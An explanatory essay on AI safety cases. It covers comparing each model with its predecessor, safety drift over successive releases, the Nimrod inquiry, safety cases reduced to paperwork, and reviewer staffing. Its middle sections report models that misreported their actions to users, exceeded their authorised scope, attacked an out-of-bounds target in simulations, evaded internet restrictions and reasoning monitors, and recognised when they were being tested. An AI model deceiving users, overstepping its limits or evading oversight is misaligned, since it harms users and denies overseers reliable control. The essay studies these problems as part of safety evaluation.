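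A developer whose model qualifies can skip some of the outside scrutiny. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki explains that the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of the report. It still has to assess the model's risks before release, although it can reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate. It also has to justify the comparison to the AI Office.

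The second condition makes this version of the argument cautious, because it covers what the models can do as well as how often they misbehave. A new top model will usually score higher than its predecessor and so won't qualify. The provisions are more useful for a smaller, cheaper model that a company launches a few weeks after its best one.

The first premise is less secure, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, much as a medical device from before 1976 can serve as a predicate. OpenAI's o3 is old enough, and its testers reportedly had only days to evaluate it. A developer couldn't use o3 as a reference if there were other good reasons to think its risks were unacceptable, but someone would first have to find those reasons.

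The Code also contains a comparison with other companies' models. A developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download. This is one of the better uses of a comparison, because a thief would gain little, but it doesn't show that either model is safe.

### Small losses can add up

No finite test can prove that two models fail at exactly the same rate. The developer therefore has to choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase in failure rate that still counts as "no worse". Even with a small margin, losses can accumulate over successive updates if the developer compares each model with the one before.

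Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a proportion *p* of attacks, and each update is allowed to be worse than the last by up to a margin *d*. The first update can have a failure rate of *p* + *d*. The second update is compared with the first, so its rate can reach *p* + 2*d*, and after *k* updates the rate can reach *p* + *kd*. The table uses an original rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points.

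| Updates | Highest rate if each model is compared with the last one | Highest rate if each model is compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Ten updates would triple the failure rate, even though each model was judged "no worse" than the last. A company that replaces its top model every 58 days would make ten updates in about 19 months.

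This is the worst case, in which every update uses up the whole margin. Some updates will probably make the model safer, and a well-designed statistical test rarely passes a model that is worse by the full margin. But developers have reasons to accept small losses in safety in exchange for fewer refusals or a more persistent agent, so the gains won't necessarily offset the losses.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates it for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. The simulation measures sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the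 other.

In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles with each update. Any single update could look like an acceptable trade-off, but two in a row made the software worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The table shows the final accuracy under different approval rules, with one figure for both sensitivity and specificity because they were nearly equal in every case.

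| Rule for approving an update | Accuracy after steady decline | Accuracy after ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never approve one | 79% | 70% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78% | 80% |

When the updates got steadily worse, comparing each one with the last approved version let through about nine, and the software ended up seven points worse than it began. Comparing with the first version prevented nearly all of this loss. But once the software had improved, it could lose most of its gains and still be no worse than the original, so this rule approved dozens of updates, many of which made the software worse.

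The best protection against both problems was to compare each update with every version approved so far and to limit the total number of mistaken approvals, though this caused some delay. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where every update was a large improvement, accuracy over the whole run averaged about 75% under this rule and 77% when each update was compared only with the last version.

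An AI developer could compare each new model with both a fixed original and the safest model it has released since. The first comparison would keep small increases in the failure rate from adding up over successive releases, and the second would make each improvement the new standard. The developer would have to keep both older models available for testing after customers lost access to them. It would also need to retest them whenever attackers found new methods, because scores from different sets of attacks aren't comparable.

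New attack methods are a harder problem. The stricter rule worked poorly when the versions' relative performance changed over time, because an update could look better during the test and turn out worse later. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier method guarantees its error rate only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. People who attack AI models deliberately change the distribution by looking for whatever the new model handles badly. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. About a dozen new top frontier models would come out in that time, so the full analysis would need to happen much more often.

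### How many tests does "no worse" take?

A small margin slows the drift, but it also requires a large test. Let *p*₁ be the old model's true failure rate, *p*₂ the new model's, and *d* the margin. The number of independent trials needed for each model is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*d* + *p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two *z* values depend on how much error the developer will tolerate. With *z*₁ = 1.645, a new model that is worse by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing. With *z*₂ = 0.842, a model with the assumed rate *p*₂ has an 80% chance of passing. If both models fail 1% of the time and the margin is 0.2 percentage points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.0198 / 0.000004, or about 31,000 trials per model.

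| Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate | Margin (percentage points) | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.2 | 31,000 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.2 | 13,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 122,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02 | 309,000 |

Halving the margin by which a new model may be worse than the last quadruples the number of trials needed. Rare failures also take many more trials to compare, and the worst failures should be the rarest. A model that is slightly safer than its predecessor needs less than half as many trials as one that is equally safe, so a developer could avoid a lot of testing by aiming for an improvement each time.

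Even with 31,000 trials, the test has a substantial error rate. An equally safe model fails one time in five, so a developer that made ten equally safe updates would have to delay or retest about two of them. A model that is worse by half the margin passes about a third of the time. If the developer keeps adjusting and resubmitting rejected models, a slightly less safe one will eventually pass.

Automated tests can reach this scale. OpenAI reported a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding product, when it released GPT-6 Astra. But a developer can't realistically recruit 31,000 people for a biological uplift study, or ask experts to make 31,000 careful attempts to break a model. For those tests, the developer would have to accept a much wider margin or argue its case some other way.

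The number of trials can also be misleading. Suppose testers write 310 attacks and generate 100 variations of each, for 31,000 trials. If a model resists one variation, it will probably resist the others too. With a correlation of just 0.1 between variations of the same attack, the test is only as precise as one with about 2,800 independent trials. Testers can recover some precision by giving both models the same prompts. If half of each model's failures are on prompts where the other also fails, about 15,000 independent prompts are enough.

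### The same failure rate can do more harm

Suppose a developer runs all these tests properly and finds that the new model's failure rate is exactly the same as the old one's. The new model could still be much more dangerous, because expected harm depends on three things:

expected harm = number of attempts × failure rate × average harm per failure

The comparison covers only how often each model fails, not how much harm a failure does. Two models might each answer 1% of requests for help with a biological weapon, but the old model's answers repeat a textbook, while the new one can diagnose why an experiment failed. If a failure by the new model does ten times as much harm, its failure rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep the expected harm the same. Showing that the lower rate has held after the next update could take ten times as many trials.

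Longer tasks cause a similar problem. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding its instructions at each step, independently of the other steps, it will do so at least once in about 1% of 100-step tasks and about 63% of 10,000-step tasks. An agent that is no worse at each step therefore becomes much riskier per task once it is good enough for people to trust it with a week's work.

The number of attempts may rise as well, because a more capable model attracts more users, some of them malicious. A developer could lower the permitted failure rate as capability grows. But it would then have to estimate how much worse a failure has become, and one advantage of comparing the new model with the last was that it avoided such estimates.

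The FDA partly addresses this problem in its 510(k) route, which clears a medical device by comparing it with one already on the market. A device whose technology raises a new kind of safety question can't use this route, however well it compares with the older device on the old questions. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should stop relying on comparison with the previous model once the new one can do something dangerous that the previous one couldn't.

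Whether a new model appears safer than the last can depend heavily on the test. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But in simulated cybersecurity tasks run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an attack on an out-of-bounds software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks in a smaller set of tests.

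The two results don't necessarily conflict. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Skill may also explain part of the increase, because a model that can't finish an attack scores zero however willing it is to try. That makes the comparison worrying, since Astra could be less inclined than its predecessor to exceed its instructions and still do so more successfully. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model scored better on alignment but became harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

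### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas.

The first was deception, as GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. The second concerned what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", or staying within the limits of what the user has allowed. The model would continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to external tools and services even when this might be unsafe, according to the interview as quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

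Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before the job is done. These improvements may be connected to its problems with scope, since an agent that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles are limits it ought to respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Jain acknowledged a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it told users about its work.

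Two other events that month are easy to confuse with this one. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, and the company then paused training and some other work on its most capable models. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then launched the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a day after the news about Astra, so it did not withdraw the whole 6.1 generation.

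OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline and still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future versions of GPT-6. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, treated the decision as normal, saying in effect that the model would not have been good for users.

The case is good evidence that a comparison can stop a release. OpenAI had a more capable model almost ready and abandoned the launch because of a decline in behaviour that capability tests alone would have missed. A strict "at least as good overall" rule might have allowed the release, if the company had decided the gains in persistence outweighed the losses.

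OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that comparisons will stop the next dangerous model. OpenAI gave no figures in these accounts for how much worse the model was, how many tests it ran or what margin it would have accepted. Jain's remark about a "bar" could refer to a fixed standard, to GPT-6 Astra's results or to both. The decision also partly suited OpenAI's commercial interests, because customers don't want a coding agent that lies about its work. A company would find it harder to hold back a model with a fault customers never notice, such as giving slightly better help to the few who ask about pathogens.

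The comparison also used GPT-6 Astra as the standard, and that model had completed forbidden attacks in 29.2% of the British institute's runs. A successor with the same rate would have counted as no worse, but few people would call that rate acceptable for an agent working without other safeguards.

OpenAI released its next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on thezvi, describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model was easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and adjusted when it refuses high-risk ones. It was also the first model released externally that met OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

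GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. As the newsletter points out, similar scores may then mean that safety has declined, because the newer model's results are less likely to reflect how it behaves in use.

OpenAI evidently judged these declines acceptable when considered alongside its stronger safeguards. It may have been right, but incomplete reporting is close to one of the faults that led it to reject GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier. If OpenAI compares its next model only with GPT-6.2 Astra, the new model could leave obstacles out of its reports just as often and still count as no worse.

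## When does repeated re-issue turn a safety case into paperwork?

A developer that re-argues only what changed, or compares each model with the last, can reuse most of an earlier safety case. If it does this every eight weeks, its staff may keep producing the document after they have stopped checking whether its claims are true. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Most of the evidence for paper safety comes from industries that change far more slowly than AI, so fast releases can't be the only cause.

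### How it happens

Suppose the developer in the biological example has released eight models, each with its own safety case, and none has caused a disaster. The ninth is nearly ready.

1. Managers announce a release date before the testers have finished. Any delay now has an obvious cost, while a weak safety case has none that anybody will notice soon.
2. Everyone expects the answer to be yes, as it was for the other eight.
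3. The author opens the last safety case and updates the model's name and scores. The rest stays, including a sentence about how often the filters catch harmful answers, which came from tests on a model that phrased its answers differently.
4. The author looks for evidence to fill the remaining gaps. There is no time for another uplift study, so a written biology test takes its place. One bad result gets a paragraph on why it probably doesn't matter.
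5. The reviewers receive 150 pages, most of which they have seen before, and have three days. They read the summary and the new scores, then approve.

A safety case can turn into paperwork without anyone lying, and some of the steps are sensible on their own, such as saving time by copying a paragraph that is still true. But authors who find that nobody objects to old text will keep more of it next time, and the ninth safety case may look more thorough than the first only because it is longer. Language models could add to the problem, because an author can now generate pages of fluent argument in minutes, so length no longer suggests that somebody did the work.

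Drew Rae and other safety researchers use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident without helping them learn much about the danger. They call the procedures and documents that pile up this way "safety clutter". These descriptions are useful, but they don't show how common the problem is.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, finished about 18 months earlier, that had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

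The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. In the executive summary, which a training firm has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he divides the blame for the safety case among three organisations:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained unfinished.
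- The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did not read BAE's reports carefully before signing them off. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk "tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave added that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The safety case also did not cover the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where fuel and heat could meet.

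Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that most people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a form to complete. A pipe on another Nimrod had burst in November 2004, during work on the safety case, and he thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He singled out ten people for serious criticism, but also blamed the circumstances they worked in. The part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years while reorganising. As early as 1998, a team that examined the Nimrod fleet had pointed to low staffing and declining experience, according to *The Nimrod Review*'s chapter on the cuts.

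The review is strong evidence about how one safety case failed, because Haddon-Cave's team investigated 30 years of the aircraft's history and could establish who had read what. It can't show how many other safety cases are as bad, since the inquiry took place only because this one ended in disaster. The conclusion known in advance and the unread reports closely match the five steps, but this was a new safety case for an old aircraft, so there was no earlier version to copy.

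In his speech, Haddon-Cave listed twelve faults of military safety cases in general. Authors made the cases long, often to justify their invoices and to give the report a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For old equipment, they often did little more than dig up design documents from decades earlier. Auditors tended to check whether authors had followed the procedure rather than whether the argument was any good.

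Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

### Does arguing for safety cause the problem?

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted to reform them, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format itself is at fault. She wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) after American officials investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill heard proposals to adopt safety cases. Her main objection is confirmation bias, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for and find evidence that it is.

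In testimony to a US Senate committee in May 2011, Leveson described a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. In a 2014 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, she said that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

Leveson thinks regulators should require a specific process instead. In the same mailing-list discussion, she argued that a process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. This seems too optimistic, since an engineer who follows a prescribed hazard analysis still has to decide which hazards to list and how serious they are. Haddon-Cave also found that people wrote many military safety cases only to comply with the rules, in the same mechanical format each time, so people could follow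 a required process mechanically too.

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas and later helped design Australia's offshore safety regulator, disputed Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he said that she gave no source for this and that the British figures do not support it. He accepted her point about confirmation bias, but said this was why Britain and Australia rely on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously.

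Leveson and Wilkinson both acknowledge that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is hard to count the accidents that a safety case prevented. Leveson relies mostly on her own reading and on known failures, while Wilkinson spent years building the systems he defends. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work on safety cases but still count confirmation bias among the credible objections. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists it among published criticisms, along with the complaint that safety cases depend on the regulatory culture around them.

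That last complaint matters a great deal for AI because Wilkinson's defence depends on a well-paid, respected regulator with the power to reject a safety case, and no such regulator oversees frontier AI developers. Until one does, confirmation bias is a bigger problem for an AI company than for a North Sea oil platform.

### Bad reasoning in published safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues checked the reasoning in three published safety cases. Two reviewers separately read each case, then agreed on a list of fallacies.

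| What the safety case was about | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all of Europe's airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that had little to do with the claim. For example, four statements supported the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three established that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't mean the training would work. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it cited a document describing what its filters should do as evidence that they work.

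The argument in the airspace case was that the whole was safe because each region was safe. It left out what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft to controllers in the next. A developer could easily repeat this error in a delta argument by checking a new tool and an old filter separately but never together.

The two reviewers agreed on only four of the 29 fallacies in the first case. Much of the difference came from one bad inference that appeared repeatedly. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked only the first few instances. Reviewer A had noticed the fault and had little reason to keep counting it, but this is still a small example of how repetition changes what a careful reader records.

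This evidence is modest. Greenwell and colleagues chose three cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and two were preliminary. They judged only the arguments, so the systems themselves may have been safe. They also did not compare successive versions of a case, so they can't say whether re-issue makes the reasoning worse. They do show that serious organisations have published safety cases with obvious gaps, and that two competent reviewers can find quite different ones.

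Checking the text of a safety case can also miss faulty reasoning that nobody wrote down. Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking out of their final list of fallacies because people are unlikely to write it in a safety case. But the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was wishful thinking, and it probably did more damage than anything written in the aircraft's safety case.

### Are AI safety cases becoming a ritual?

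When Feakins and colleagues warn of paper safety in AI, their main objection is that authors start the safety case only after the model is finished. Defenders of safety cases in older industries have a good answer to this complaint. Habli and his co-authors reject as false the premise that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. But Habli also helped write the 2026 criticism of AI safety cases, so he evidently thinks the complaint is fair when applied to AI, though not to other industries.

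AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this history supports the AI version only if developers adopt the methods as well as the name. They say a company that just presents some evidence when it releases a model should call that something else.

They also object to turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because an argument should depend on the particular system. This is awkward for a developer with a new model every eight weeks, since a template is most of what it can reuse after each round of training. A reasonable compromise would be to reuse the template's questions but answer them again for each model, because the previous model's answers may not hold for the new one.

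Feakins and colleagues examined research papers and sketches of safety cases, not the documents that companies use to make release decisions. They accept that the researchers behind those sketches test models rigorously and don't set out to write confirmatory documents. Their warning is therefore a plausible prediction, not evidence that AI companies already approve safety cases unread. There is some evidence of time pressure. OpenAI, for example, sent invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o before it had finished testing the model. But a company can rush its tests without writing an empty argument, or the reverse.

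AI safety researchers disagree about whether writing a safety case helps. Ryan Greenblatt thinks it has bad "epistemic effects" because researchers think less clearly when they start from the position that the model is safe. He would prefer them to collect evidence about the risks. Feakins and colleagues answer that preparing a proper safety case involves collecting this evidence throughout development. Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 report *Safety Cases*, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. He says that working on safety cases made him take seriously dangerous behaviour that is too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use.

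Greenblatt and Clymer may both be right, but about different points in a model's development. A researcher who writes the argument while the company can still change the model may discover a missing test, whereas one who writes it the week before launch is more likely to explain why the test wasn't necessary. Even a technically excellent test can be a formality. Greenblatt has a related worry about tests that would count towards a safety case if the model passed but would change nobody's plans if it failed.

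### Would slower releases prevent it?

The Nimrod team had nearly four years to write one safety case and still produced a bad one, which is a serious objection to blaming speed. An adviser didn't read the reports, a problem that extra time would not have solved.

However, people in slow industries can also be short of time, even on a long project. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's staff had rushed the work and cut corners. Fast releases could also produce the "safe anyway" belief sooner. The Nimrod earned its reputation over three decades, while Anthropic launched 15 models in about 14 months. After 15 launches without a catastrophe, many people would relax. They would have little reason to, because before this fire Nimrods had flown for about 17 years with all three of the design flaws that Haddon-Cave identified.

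Frequent updates have some advantages. The people who wrote the last safety case probably still work at the company and remember its weak points, whereas people writing cases for old military aircraft had to reconstruct decades-old decisions. Short updates are also easier to review. If only 12 of 150 pages have changed, a reviewer can read those 12 properly in an afternoon, and may do a better job than someone who receives 150 new pages every five years.

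But a reviewer who reads only the changes will miss any old sentence that has become false. They would skip the claim about how often the filters catch harmful answers, because nobody had edited it. One remedy is to choose some unchanged claims at random and ask the author to prove that they still hold. If ten of 100 unchanged claims are out of date, checking ten at random would find at least one of them about two times in three, and checking 20 would do so about nine times in ten. This would take far less time than checking everything, and authors would know that somebody might ask about any line they copied.

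The best evidence that writing a safety case exposes gaps comes from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes. Vectra found good support for the claim that Britain's safety case rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before. Opinions were more divided on whether the rules improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, which are weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be.

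The benefit may also shrink with repetition. A company thinks through its operations for the first time when it writes its first safety case, and the ninth will not teach it as much unless the writers look for something new. A large increase in a model's capabilities would be a good reason to write the case from scratch.

### How to recognise a ritual

Readers can't tell for certain from a safety case whether its writers believed it. The signs below are easier to check, although each could mislead.

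| What to check | Worrying answer | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | No review has ever delayed, restricted or changed a release | The models may all have been acceptable |
| Copied claims | Nobody recorded who rechecked them, or how | Some parts, such as an analysis of how an attack could happen, really do stay the same |
| Unresolved hazards | There are none, or there are many with no person responsible | An honest list looks worse than a dishonest one |
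| Bad results | No test result would have stopped the release | A company can set a limit that no model would ever reach |
| Reviewers' questions | They asked few, mostly about wording | They may have raised the serious ones earlier, in conversation |
| Staff who run the system | They have never heard of the safety case | They may know about it and still ignore it |

The Nimrod safety case would have done badly on most of these. It left hazards open, the people who flew and maintained the aircraft didn't know about it, and the independent adviser asked no intelligent questions at the handover. A reviewer could have found all of this before the accident without understanding the aircraft's fuel system.

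Changed decisions are probably the most useful sign that a review is more than a ritual, since a ritual by definition doesn't affect what the company does. But outsiders need to know how many changes to expect. Suppose a company's reviewers approve 14 releases in a row. If about one release in six deserved rejection, a good review process would approve all 14 only about 8% of the time. If one in 50 did, it would approve them all about 75% of the time. An unbroken run of approvals is therefore suspicious only if there is some reason to think problems are common.

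Decisions short of refusing a release give more information because they happen more often. A reviewer might have made the company tighten a filter, repeat a test or limit a feature to trusted customers. Asking for specific examples is better than asking for a total, since a company that has to publish a total could inflate it with trivial corrections. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that does not show whether the decision depended on a written safety case.

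The wording of a safety case matters too. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, the safety researchers at York whose advice Haddon-Cave endorsed, recommend arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and listing where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for the same reason, but the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. The list is the more valuable part of the advice, because reviewers can see whether the same items are still on it eight weeks later.

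Outsiders can do some of this checking. System cards are public, so anyone can compare two of them and ask why a paragraph about safeguards is identical for two different models. But usually only a company's own staff can see what reviewers objected to and which releases the company changed in response.

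## Are there enough people, computing power and access to do the work?

A serious review of a safety case requires people with the time, skills and access to question it. By a rough calculation, about 55 reviewers could examine 40 frontier models a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) alone has more technical staff than that. But extra staff won't help much while developers decide how long and how heavily outside testers can use a model.

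### Who does the testing now?

AISI lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing equipment in national programmes, worth over £1.5 billion. In a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute calls itself the "largest and best-funded team" of its kind in the world. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

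Only some of those staff are available to test new releases, because AISI also studies safeguards, alignment, how AI influences people, and how society can prepare for AI.

The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has much less money. Until the government recently renamed it, it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. IFP, an American think tank, counts about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes part of a two-year government loan. It estimates that the centre could run basic tests on $26 million a year but would need $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards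 and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million.

CAISI's problems go beyond money. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and AP reports that it has stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd had already asked White House officials in June to have it resume publishing, according to his office's press release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI's Frontier Assessment team was not hiring at the end of September, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

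The centre still has capable staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and cites two sources who say it continues to test frontier models. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of this testing it does. The models it evaluated in 2026 include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which are open-weight, so it could test them without the developers' help.

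Developers that follow the Code of Practice send the EU AI Office reports on their models' risks, so the office needs people who can tell whether a report is convincing. EU law recommends, but does not require, that large developers bring in outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Among the independent evaluators, METR has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced roughly $71 million in commitments in August 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), for example, announced about $17 million from a group of donors, more than METR's total contributions for that year.

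METR's recent output also gives some idea of how much a well-funded evaluator can do. Between March and June 2026, it published a report on the risk that AI agents inside four companies could escape control, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews of companies' own risk assessments, and several pieces of research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched ten models in those four months. METR never set out to review all of them, so a model's release does not imply that METR has reviewed it.

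### How many reviewers would it take?

The calculation below is illustrative. It estimates the staff needed to review every release from scratch:

reviewers = releases per year × person-weeks per review ÷ working weeks per person per year

If there are 40 releases a year, each review takes 60 person-weeks and each person works 44 weeks a year, reviewing every release requires about 55 reviewers (40 × 60 ÷ 44). If each review lasts six weeks, ten people work on it and, on average, between four and five reviews are open at any time (40 × 6 ÷ 52).

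Forty releases a year is somewhat more than the 31 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now average between them, which leaves room for other developers. The 60 person-weeks are a guess, but not an unreasonably high one. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Three teams of five, one each for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, would use 60 person-weeks in that time.

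The table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Reviewers needed | Reviews open at once |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 55 | 4.6 |
| Review only the three companies' top models, about 16 a year | 22 | 1.8 |
| Also review a product change every ten days at each of the three companies, making 150 reviews a year | 205 | 17.3 |
| 15 person-weeks per review | 14 | 4.6 |
| 240 person-weeks per review | 218 | 4.6 |
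| 40 working weeks per person | 60 | 4.6 |
| Each review lasts 12 weeks | 55 | 9.2 |

In the formula, doubling either the number of releases or the effort per review doubles the staff needed. Effort matters more in practice because it is much more uncertain. Anyone can count releases, but effort depends on what people decide a review should include. Rerunning automated tests might take a small team a week or two, while a new uplift study and months of expert attacks could easily take several hundred person-weeks. Disagreements about whether there are enough reviewers are therefore largely about how thorough a review has to be.

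Staffing for the average workload would also leave too few people in busy periods. If every six-week review had to finish on the model's launch date, reviews for at least eight launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have been open on 1 September 2026, and they would have needed 80 people. A staff of 55 has about 46 people at work in an average week. The institute would have to hire enough people for the busiest periods, delay some models or do some reviews badly.

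### What would the reviewers cost?

IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at the American centre at about $350,000 a year, so 55 of them would cost $19 million. Adding support staff, other overheads, outside contracts and computing brings the total in its budget model to about $28 million. That is close to the White House's request for 2027 and nearly three times what the centre gets now. Even with the requested budget, the centre would have nothing left for its other duties, such as standards and the assessment of Chinese models.

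This is not much money for a government. IFP notes that even its $84 million budget is about the price of one F-35 fighter. Hiring is probably harder than funding, because people qualified for this work can usually earn more at the companies they would be reviewing. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 and says the centre would have to pay senior researchers above the normal federal limit to compete.

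IFP may also have underestimated the work of keeping tests current. It expects most of the engineering to come early, because a finished set of tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". That seems doubtful for frontier models. Axios describes many of them as outgrowing existing cybersecurity benchmarks, and Cisco built a new benchmark because the old ones could no longer measure its own models. If all the leading models score 95%, testers can't use the benchmark to tell which is more dangerous. IFP hopes engineers will move from building tests to running them, but they can't do that if the institute has to keep replacing its tests.

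### Why more staff would not be enough

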